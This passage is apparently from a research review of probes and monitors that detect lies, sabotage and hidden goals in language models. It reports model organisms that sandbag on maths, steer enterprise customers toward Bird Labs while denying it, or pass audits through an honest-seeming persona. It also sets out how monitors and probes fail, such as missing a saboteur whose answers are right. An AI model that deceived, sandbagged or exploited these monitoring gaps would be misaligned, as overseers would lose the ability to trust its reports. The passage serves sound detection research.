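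The comparison may favour the probes. In the transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues print, the system prompt with the side task is in context when the probe reads the activations, but it is not included in the text monitors' input. A probe could therefore get some of its score by detecting the order to sabotage.

The SHADE-Arena counts show how far that would take it. For the largest Qwen model, the harmless steps consist of 11,021 from honest runs and 5,875 from sabotage runs before the sabotage began. A probe that detected only the order would rank every sabotage step above the steps from honest runs but do no better than chance against the rest. Its AUROC would be

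(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 ≈ 0.83

The probes scored far higher, so they must have detected something about the sabotage itself. But an agent with its own goal would have no such order in its context, so we can't tell from these tests how well the probes would work on it.

#### More data and larger models

To measure the effect of training set size, the researchers trained all four probes on samples of different sizes and tested them on three large models. Increasing the training data from 39,000 transcripts to the full set of about 153,000 raised the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena in all twelve combinations of probe and model, and in nine the gain was too consistent to attribute to chance. Most gains were 0.01 or less, partly because many of the probes were already close to the maximum score, but the MLP ensemble on Kimi K3 gained 0.175.

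The variety of the data mattered less than its amount. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed AUROC by at most 0.005. With only 6,000, using multiple families instead of one raised AUROC by up to 0.049.

Training on many kinds of lie made surprisingly little difference, given that in Hopkins and colleagues' experiments, detectors trained on some kinds did poorly on others. The shared format may explain this, since most FIBS families end with a question about the assistant's conduct and a short answer, as does every step in the sabotage tests. If transfer depends on surface similarity, recasting sabotage as a familiar kind of question could matter as much as training on many kinds of lie, but nobody has tested this directly.

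The probes worked better on larger models, as in Cooney's experiment. At a 1% false-alarm rate on SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 14% of sabotage steps by the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and 73% of those by the largest. But the simplest probe, the linear ensemble, sometimes did worse than the others. On Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, its AUROC was 0.89, while the EFC and axial probes reached 0.98.

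### Falsehoods the transcript can't settle

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested introspective falsehoods in three ways. In each, they compared the probes with a much simpler signal, which they call the self-report logit. After a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", it is

log P("No") − log P("Yes")

computed from the model's own output probabilities. It needs no training data and no activations. A model can answer "Yes" and still give "No" a higher probability than it would after an honest reply.

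The first test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way in ten neutral attempts. The researchers then told it that the answer key marked a particular option as correct. Sometimes the model abandoned its earlier answer and argued for that option without mentioning the key. If it then said it would have given the same answer without the key, it was lying. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe detected these lies almost perfectly, but the self-report logit did about as well.

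The second test used politically sensitive questions from Casademunt and colleagues' study of censored models. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, while the self-report logit scored between 0.70 and 0.96 across the Qwen models. In this test, the activations clearly provided information that the self-report logit missed. The alarm thresholds also transferred. With thresholds set on honest training transcripts, the axial probe and the MLP ensemble caught 86–100% of false answers from the larger Qwen models and flagged at most 4% of true ones.

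These results cover only clear-cut cases. A judge scored every answer for falsehood, and the researchers kept only those near the two ends of the scale, which left out 81–92% of each model's answers. The true answers came from as few as two questions in one model, so a probe could score higher by recognising the question. The labels, like those in Casademunt and colleagues' study, also don't separate lies from honest mistakes.

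### Hidden goals

The last test comes closest to the trained-in lies that worry developers. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of Cooney's organisms and trained an eighth, which recommends a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. For each organism, they compared false denials of its own goal with true denials of the others' goals. They trained a separate axial probe on each organism's activations and removed the organism's reasoning from the transcript before reading it.

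| Hidden behaviour | Probe's AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe catches at a 2% false-alarm limit | Probe's AUROC after an example of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 0.98 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 0.99 |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 0.96 |
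| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 0.88 |
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 1.00 |

The probe was trained mainly on contextual falsehoods, but it did well on five of the eight organisms, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. The self-report logit had a slightly higher median, 0.913 against 0.908, and did better on four of the organisms. On average, then, the probe detected no more than the model's own answer probabilities did. The probe is still useful because it did better on political falsehoods and some of the organisms. A model that learned to control its answers might also defeat the self-report logit before the probe, but none of these tests tried either method on such a model.

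With false alarms limited to 2%, the probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies. An auditor can ask a model many questions, so a moderate catch rate may be enough to raise suspicion, but it isn't enough to rule out lying.

#### The maths sandbagger

The probe did worst on the organism that underperforms on maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that when this organism denied having a hidden goal, it didn't believe it had one. They point out that in its reasoning it tends to write that it has been "trained to" underperform, whereas the other organisms state their secret as a fact. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better than the probe with an AUROC of 0.80, but this was still the oracle's lowest score on any organism.

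They then placed an example of the behaviour before the denial. The organism first answered a maths question wrongly and was then asked about underperforming. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The researchers conclude that the probe works and that the organism needed a reminder of its goal.

However, the example also changes the kind of falsehood. Once the transcript contains a wrong answer, a reader who can do the maths has evidence against the denial. The probe was trained on falsehoods that contradict earlier text, so its higher score doesn't show that it can detect a hidden belief.

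The explanation is also hard to reconcile with how the researchers chose the lies, since they kept only denials whose reasoning had just stated the hidden behaviour. If that reasoning reflects a belief, the probe missed a lie. If it is a learned script, Cooney's main check on belief is weaker than it looks, at least for this organism. This is an example of Smith and colleagues' labelling problem. Unless researchers decide beforehand what counts as belief, they can explain away almost any missed lie by arguing that the model didn't believe it was lying.

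#### A goal that depends on the customer

The Bird Labs organism's behavior depends on one line in its system prompt, which identifies the user as either an enterprise customer or a free-tier user. For enterprise customers, the organism steers answers about computer chips toward Bird Labs and denies doing so. For free-tier users, it behaves like the original model. On held-out questions about chips, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 cases for enterprise customers and in none for free-tier users.

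The probe caught 94% of the enterprise denials and separated them from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial, with an AUROC of 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the two settings as different personas and suggest that the free-tier persona doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, its denial is true and the probe is right not to flag it. But an auditor who tested only the free-tier persona would then clear a model that deceives its enterprise customers, and a better lie detector wouldn't prevent this because the free-tier persona isn't lying.

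The 0.75 also needs explaining, since a perfect detector should be at chance when neither set of answers contains lies. The organism's training may have left a faint trace of the goal even in the free-tier persona. Or the probe may respond partly to the questions, which differ between denials of the organism's own goal and denials of other goals. In that case, the scores for the other organisms are probably somewhat inflated too. One control provides evidence against a large effect from the questions. When two organisms denied the same goal and only one had it, the probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995, but this control covered only one goal.

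### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their own probes as highly effective on hidden goals and Cooney's as ineffective. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. In the summary, Cooney emphasises balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, where the better probe scored 0.65, but both probes scored 0.75 by AUROC.

An appendix to Hollinsworth and colleagues' paper compares the two on the seven shared hidden behaviours, using AUROC and honest answers to control questions. The last column gives the range for simple linear probes trained on FIBS, each reading one of the four deeper layers.

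| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe | Single-layer linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare, flattery, citations and self-promotion | about 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72–0.80 |
| User's gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Maths sandbagger | about 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74–0.86 |

The medians differ by 0.19. The axial probe's design accounts for 0.09 of this gap if we compare the probe with the best single-layer probe, and for all of it if we compare it with the worst. That leaves at most about 0.11 for everything else, including the training data. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on the organism's own lies about cities, while FIBS contains nothing the organisms wrote. So on-policy training data gave no obvious advantage here, which is consistent with Hopkins and colleagues' result.

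The studies also differ in their questions, their honest answers and the models they use. Cooney's figures combine model organisms built from two Qwen models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one, in which training had instilled the gender beliefs more firmly.

The axial probe also had the advantage of reading the organisms' replies with their reasoning included. Both groups had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret, so this selection favours the axial probe as well as Cooney's chain-of-thought judge. In the earlier test, which removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the axial probe's median on the same seven organisms was 0.90. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, about the same as the Did-You-Lie probe. That comparison isn't perfectly matched either, because Cooney's method lets the model reason again before it answers the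 follow-up question.

Training an axial probe on Cooney's lies about cities and a Did-You-Lie probe on FIBS would separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the probe design. Neither group reports doing this.

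## What do probes pick up instead of truth or deceit?

A probe learns whatever separates failures from non-failures in its training data, and that is rarely truth or deceit alone. False sentences tend to be unlikely text, wrong answers cluster in hard subjects, and most models that lie in experiments have an instruction to lie in their prompt. Each of these can be a confounder, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to mark. Researchers expose confounders by testing probes on data where the feature no longer predicts the label.

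### How a confounder inflates a score and then reverses it

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let c be a confounder, such as +1 for likely text and −1 for unlikely text. Suppose that c always equals t in the training data, and that training produces a probe with the score t + 2c, where a high score means "true". On new data, the result depends on how c relates to t:

| New data | True statements score | False statements score | AUROC |
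|---|---|---|---|
| c always equals t | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| c is unrelated to t | 3 or −1 | 1 or −3 | 0.75 |
| c is always the opposite of t | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The same probe can look perfect, mediocre or completely inverted, depending on the test dataset. Held-out examples from the training dataset won't reveal that the probe relies on a confounder, because the confounder matches the label there too. A transfer score of 0.75 doesn't rule this out either, since this probe reached that score while relying more on the confounder than on truth.

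Marks and Tegmark used this reasoning to explain why truth probes fail on negated sentences, where statements that pair a city with a closely associated country tend to be false. They predicted that training on statements together with their opposites would reduce the effect of such features, and it did. Adding "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" improved average accuracy on other datasets, even though most of them were not about numbers.

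### Likely and unlikely text

Language models learn by predicting text, so a probe may well pick up how plausible a statement is instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the log-probability that Llama 2 70B gives it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, the model rates France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

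One experiment tested how well probes trained only on plausibility could separate true statements from false ones. It used 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to an earlier Llama model. Probes trained to tell these two endings apart were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable.

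Plausibility can't account for everything that truth probes do, but it could account for some of their successes. For example, probes trained on number comparisons transferred well to Spanish vocabulary, but truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in that dataset. Success on negated statements is better evidence that probes track truth, because a probe that relied on plausibility would tend to get those statements backwards.

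The correlation between plausibility and truth also complicates the causal evidence. Adding the plausibility direction to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations on false Spanish translations moved its output 70% of the way to its usual value for true translations, compared with 85% for the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the plausibility direction worked so well because likely translations are nearly always true.

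*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) proposes a different confounder, whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge. Detectors can distinguish invented answers from recalled facts because the model's internal states differ, but they struggle when a wrong answer comes from the same recall process as a right one. The paper finds that these errors are more common on popular topics, where users may be least inclined to check.

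### Hard subjects and easy questions

A probe can also predict errors from the question, by recognising subjects the model is bad at. Incomplete answer keys make this worse, because a probe can learn which subjects they affect. One key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that names another of his fields is marked wrong.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer wrongly. They fed each question to a separate text encoder, which at 22.7 million parameters is too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on its output. They compared this classifier with a probe on Llama's own activations, read before it answered. The table gives AUROC for one dataset of short answers (ParaRel) and one of longer answers (Explain).

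| Test questions | Question text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects as in training | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain, same subjects as in training | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel subjects seen in training, a text classifier with no access to Llama achieved most of the probe's apparent performance. On new subjects, the probe's score fell by 0.18 and the classifier's by 0.25, which suggests that much of what both had learned was which subjects Llama tends to get wrong.

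Seo and colleagues subtract the text classifier's score from the probe's and treat the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On new subjects, the remainder is 0.13 for ParaRel and 0.07 for Explain. This is only a rough guide, because a better text encoder might detect more cues in the questions and shrink the remainder. But a probe can also match the text classifier's score without using the same cues.

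### Cues in the answer

Many hallucination benchmarks supply ready-made answers, and the wrong ones may be worded differently from the right ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a simple measure of word overlap between the wrong answer and the reference answer, which used no activations, scored 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the most widely used benchmarks. The paper's own probe, which reads how activations change between upper layers, scored 0.96 on the ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

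They attribute most of that drop to how the benchmark was built. Some of it probably comes from the switch to the model's own mistakes, which are harder to detect than mistakes someone else wrote.

Some probes still worked when the model wrote the answers. On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as freely generated, two supervised probes reached 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B. That figure needs care because their main results give the word-overlap measure 0.77 on HaluBench, although they describe it elsewhere as being at chance on such data. On RAGTruth, the same two probes scored below 0.5, but they had only about 400 training examples. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 on the same collection with 15,090 examples, using observer models. The near-chance result may therefore be due more to the amount of training data than to the activations.

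#### Four classes instead of two

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tries to remove answer cues through the training labels. The researchers sampled up to 32 different answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions and appended the word "True" or "False" to every answer. The probe reads the activation at that added word and has to predict whether the tag fits:

| Model's answer | Tag | Does the tag fit? |
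|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Yes |
| Correct | False | No |
| Wrong | True | No |
| Wrong | False | Yes |

If correct answers tend to be short, a conventional probe can score well by measuring length. Here, all four classes are equally common, so short answers carry a fitting tag exactly half the time. Neither length nor the tag alone predicts whether the tag fits.

The researchers compared small four-class neural-network probes trained this way with conventional binary probes, which read the end of the answer and predict whether it is correct. They trained both types only on TriviaQA. Each cell gives the four-class probe's AUROC, then the binary probe's.

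| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

On the training task, the binary probes matched or beat the four-class probes in two of the three models. On the other two datasets, where the model wrote its own answers to the questions, the four-class probes did better in five of six comparisons. We would expect this if the binary probes had learned cues specific to TriviaQA answers.

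The change of token position could also explain the result. The four-class probe reads the model's activations just after a proposed verdict. The verdict may prompt the model to evaluate the answer, much as adding a question and an answer cue changed the truth directions in Poulis and colleagues' experiments. Training a binary probe at the same added word would separate the two explanations, and the researchers name this as the next step. The scores are also modest, and all three models are small.

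Even with these labels, a probe can combine the tag with a cue such as answer length. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long answers are wrong. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones will be right 70% of the time without representing correctness. The researchers acknowledge that their neural-network probes might be doing something like this.

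A linear probe can't combine the two unless the model has already combined them, so the linear results are more informative. The best linear probes scored 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA and 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval, so some signal remains, but it is weaker.

### The instruction to lie

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan et al.) argues that instruction-pair probes detect the intent to deceive. But the probes' training labels record only which instruction the model received, and the model may not have obeyed it.

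Jayabahu works out how closely the two labels agree. If the model lies in a fraction d₀ of cases under the honest instruction and d₁ under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, then "received the deceptive instruction" matches "lied" in a fraction

½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

of cases. With d₀ = 0.1 and d₁ = 0.8, that is 0.85. A fully obedient model gives 1, and then no amount of such data can show which of the two the probe has learned.

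Jayabahu used the secret-bit game with allies and rivals to test whether probes detect lies or only the instruction to deceive. In one control, the model's reply was replaced with inserted text that gave no value for the bit, so no reply was a lie. The probes still distinguished cases by the instruction that came before the reply. In another control, every case had the deceptive instruction, and Jayabahu measured whether the probes scored lies higher than true answers. In the two test sets with enough lies and true answers to compare, the AUROC was 0.61 and 0.08, where 0.5 is chance.

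Results on two test sets from one artificial game show that detecting an instruction to deceive is different from detecting a lie, so evaluations of instruction-pair probes should include models that disobey their instructions. These results don't show that such probes generally miss lies, and some of the probes transfer well to realistic scenarios.

### Which model wrote the text

The largest drop in performance was in a detector that didn't use activations. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in the ICLR 2026 workshop paper *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tried to detect sandbagging from text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the written responses. Their classifier caught 89% of deceptive responses when the honest and deceptive text came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both came from the same model.

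When given only honest text from two different models, the classifier told the two models apart almost as readily as it had told deceptive text from honest text. It had therefore learned to recognise each model's writing rather than its deception.

Lin and colleagues found a similar flaw in trusted monitoring, where a model the developers trust reads another model's output and rates how suspicious it is. The ratings largely followed whether the answers were wrong, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. Such a monitor would flag honest models that make mistakes and would miss a saboteur whose answers are right.

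An alternative that looks for inconsistency did better, catching 67% of sandbagging with 5% false alarms. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model that lacks an ability tends to fail in the same way however the question is phrased, while a model that feigns incompetence has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices vary. Sandbagging can therefore leave traces in text, which the classifier that collapsed to 2% failed to detect.

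Activation probes can have the same problem in a less obvious form. If the deceptive examples come from a fine-tuned model organism and the honest ones from the model it was built from, a probe can succeed by detecting the fine-tuning. Comparing the probe's scores on honest answers from the two models would reveal this, as the same comparison did for the text classifier.

### Information already in the output

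A probe may also detect errors using information that is available without it. The model produces its answer from its activations, so the activations contain much of the information in the answer. That information may be good evidence of an error, so it isn't strictly a confounder. But a high score based on it doesn't show that reading the activations improves on reading the answer.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations add to other signals of error. They built a strong detector from the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated samples and, on one task, the model's stated confidence. They then added a single probe score and compared the detector's results with and without it on the same test data.

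The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and supplies its catalogue number. An answer counts as an error if it contains a catalogue number that doesn't exist. The second task is multiple choice.

| Task and model | Without activations | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
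| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the recall task, a probe's AUROC of 0.944 looks strong on its own, but adding the probe improved the combined detector by only 0.002. Reading Qwen's activations from separate statements about each catalogue number raised the probe's AUROC to 0.978, but the improvement rose only to 0.004. On multiple choice, weaker probes improved the combined detector more, and activations alone beat all the other signals combined.

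The gains of 0.004 and 0.039 differ mostly because a detector at 0.989 has almost no room to improve. In all four rows, the gain is between 14% and 17% of the distance to a perfect score.

The recall baseline's score may also be inflated. A detector given only the catalogue number reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, but the same numbers could appear in both training and test data, so it could have memorised which ones were invented. Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how it would do on numbers it had never seen. Activations might be more useful there, or in any other case where the output cues don't transfer.

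The comparison is at least as important for lies, because in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of hidden goals, the model's own yes-or-no probabilities matched the probe on average.

### What passing a control proves

Each control tests only one or a few alternative explanations, so a probe that passes may still rely on something nobody tested. Marks and Tegmark ruled out plausibility as a full explanation but say they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" because their statements are simple and uncontroversial. Rathmayr and colleagues point out that their training and test answers follow the same annotation rules. A probe could therefore get the same test score by learning the annotators' conventions instead of whether the passage supports the answer.

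Stronger controls make the label depend on two things together, so that neither predicts it alone. With Hollinsworth and colleagues' model organisms, whether a denial is a lie depends on both the organism and the hidden goal it denies. One comparison keeps the organism fixed and varies the goal, while another keeps the denial fixed and varies the organism. A probe that detected only the organism would fail the first comparison, and one that detected only the topic would fail the second. In the second, their probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

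That rules out a lot, but the lying organism differs from the honest one in more than belief. It was also trained on many conversations about the goal, which may change its activations whenever the goal comes up. The probe might detect that change rather than a conflict between what the organism says and what it believes.

In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, but that score could have come from reading the bit as the prompt stated it. Jayabahu therefore also tried a version where the model has to work out the bit from two queue lengths and a rule. A probe trained on that version was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B and reached 1.000 only in later layers, so it wasn't simply reading a copy of the prompt.

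But a probe can read a signal that the model doesn't use. In the model that always lied to rivals, adding the direction learned from the stated bit to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths and layers tested. Jayabahu also took directions that had passed the control in the first version and applied them unchanged to the second. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes refitted on the second version were perfect.

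## Is there one internal signal of truth, or many?

Language models probably represent different kinds of truth along partly overlapping directions in activation space, rather than along a single direction or entirely separate ones. If one direction marked falsehood in every setting, poor transfer would come from the training data, and using data without the confounders described above would fix it. If each task had its own direction, a monitor would need labelled examples of every failure it has to catch.

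### Three positions

Some researchers argue for one general truth direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler called truth universal because their direction t_G works on both affirmative and negated sentences. Liu and colleagues proposed a "universal truthfulness hyperplane" in 2024, after a probe trained on more than 40 datasets also worked on new tasks. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about neurons, the individual units of the network. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, to identify neurons linked to truthfulness. Suppressing those neurons also hurt performance on other benchmarks, so they conclude that the neurons encode truth regardless of subject. But the neurons might instead do something that any question-answering task requires.

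Azizian and colleagues hold that each task has its own direction, and conclude that a model's "geometries of truth" are irreconcilable. Orgad and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2025, after finding that probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also find a different direction for each type of task, although the title suggests a single one.

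*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that some directions separate true from false in every domain, while others do so in a few domains or only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so how well it transfers depends on how much of that mixture also works in the new domain.

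### The case for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues compared the weights of the probes they had trained on seven question-answering datasets. The usual measure is the cosine similarity,

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (|w_A||w_B|)

which is 1 if two probes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. TriviaQA and NQ, whose probes worked well on each other's questions, scored above 0.7. The correlation of 0.59 between similarity and transfer, mentioned earlier, is based on these cosines.

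The paper describes probes with a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, while orthogonal directions are 90° apart. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Probes with a cosine of 0.4 would therefore be far more similar than chance would explain.

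They then trained sparse probes by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. These probes performed as well as the originals, but for most pairs of tasks they shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. For TriviaQA and NQ, the overlap was above 30%. Low overlap is weaker evidence of separate signals than it looks, because several coordinates often carry the same information. The penalty tends to keep one of them and drop the rest, and small differences between datasets can decide which one it keeps.

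Their best evidence comes from trying to rebuild one task's probe out of the others. Given probes θ₁ to θ₆ for six tasks, they looked for the mixture

θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α₆θ₆

that best separated right from wrong answers on the seventh. They used the seventh task's own labels to choose the six α values, so the mixture had a large advantage over an ordinary transferred probe. It still did worse than a probe trained freely on that task, which means that the best direction for the task lay outside anything the other six could produce. Pooling the six datasets to train one probe also led to substantial drops on the seventh. A more flexible detector, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose among them, did no better than the pooled linear probe.

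These results rule out all seven tasks using exactly the same direction, but each task could still use a shared direction as well as one of its own. In that case, a mixture of the other tasks' probes could recover the shared direction but would still perform worse than a probe that also captured the task-specific one.

Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered in the sum. But only conflicting directions would interfere, and seven identical probes would add up to the same probe, so this result is consistent with either one internal signal of truth or many.

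### Probes at right angles can agree

Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that the cosine is a poor guide. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 questions for each of three tasks: ARC (school science questions), high-school biology from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. In two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, every pair of directions had a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15.

They argue that the ARC direction failed on TruthfulQA because the two datasets' directions were nearly at right angles. But in two of the models, the ARC direction was also nearly at right angles to the MMLU direction, and it still worked on related MMLU subjects. Using it to choose answers there was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the models' own probabilities. Right angles therefore may not explain the failure on TruthfulQA, unless most of the success on MMLU came from a third model,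 whose directions overlapped more.

Ying and colleagues explain how this can happen. The ordinary cosine gives every coordinate equal weight, but activations vary mostly along a few directions. In their data, the effective number of directions was below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weight on a direction along which activations hardly vary has almost no effect on its scores, but it counts fully in the cosine.

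They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The result is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Take two probes, w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Suppose the test data have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate, a variance of 1 along the second, and no covariance between them. The numerator is then 100 − 1 = 99, and each square root is √101, so the Mahalanobis version is 99/101 ≈ 0.98. Four activations with exactly these variances show why:

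| Activation | Score from w_A | Score from w_B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 11 | 9 |
| (10, −1) | 9 | 11 |
| (−10, 1) | −9 | −11 |
| (−10, −1) | −11 | −9 |

Both probes score the first two activations far higher than the last two, and differ only in how they order the activations within each pair. If the first coordinate encodes truth, the two "orthogonal" probes are equally good.

In a similar result with real probes, the definitional and empirical probes had an ordinary cosine similarity near zero, yet the definitional probe classified empirical claims almost perfectly. Across pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, the Mahalanobis similarity between a probe and one trained on the test domain explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

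#### Why the fit is so good

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive this relationship. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the two classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new task is also easy to separate with its own best probe, the Mahalanobis similarity to that probe is approximately

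s/√(4 + s²)

Both formulas flatten out in a similar way as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

| s | Mahalanobis similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.71 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

As a rule of thumb, AUROC is about 0.5 plus 0.56 times the similarity. The relationship held in three models, at several layers, and for concepts unrelated to truth, such as an author's gender. R² was at least 0.93 in all eight conditions, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. R² was lower, at 0.79, when the comparison used difference-of-means probes.

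The derivation also makes the 0.98 less surprising. A probe trained on the test domain is nearly always right on that domain, so any probe whose scores correlate with it must be mostly right too. The Mahalanobis similarity is nearly another way of writing the AUROC, and it requires labelled examples from the new domain. It can't show that a shared direction exists. Where Azizian and colleagues' probes failed to transfer, the Mahalanobis similarity was probably low too, since an AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.18.

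Ying and colleagues' result means that the low ordinary cosines are not independent evidence for separate directions. Other experiments support this. A probe's weights don't have to resemble the signal it reads, because some of them only cancel noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes in two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the pattern of activations it was reading was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. That pattern was almost identical to the difference between the class averages, with a cosine of 0.99. So a probe's weights and the difference between class averages, two standard ways of describing one signal in the same data, would count as nearly orthogonal by Azizian and colleagues' cut-off.

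Two probes with a fairly high cosine similarity can also perform very differently. In four of the models that Jayabahu rewarded for lying to rivals, the probe trained only on answers to allies and the probe trained on answers to both groups had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59. On answers to rivals, the ally-only probe in such a pair could score close to 0 while the other scored 1.000.

### Removing directions to see what is left

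Ying and colleagues argue mainly that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction, because that particular probe may have missed it. To look for directions that generalize to different degrees, they removed some directions from the activations and checked what a new probe could still detect.

Their first method, stratified iterative nullspace projection, looks for the two ends of the spectrum:

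1. Train a probe on all domains together, and call its direction v, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove v from every activation by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. The new activations have no component along v, so no later probe can use it.
3. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat. This gives a series of directions at right angles to one another, each trained on all domains.
4. Remove further directions in the same way, this time training on groups of related domains.
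5. Train probes on single domains, using the activations left after all these removals.

The first five directions trained on all domains did well in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. Ying and colleagues report inconsistent numbers for the fourth step, so the total number of directions removed is somewhere between 14 and 22. After these directions were removed, probes trained on one domain still classified that domain well, but most were close to chance on the others.

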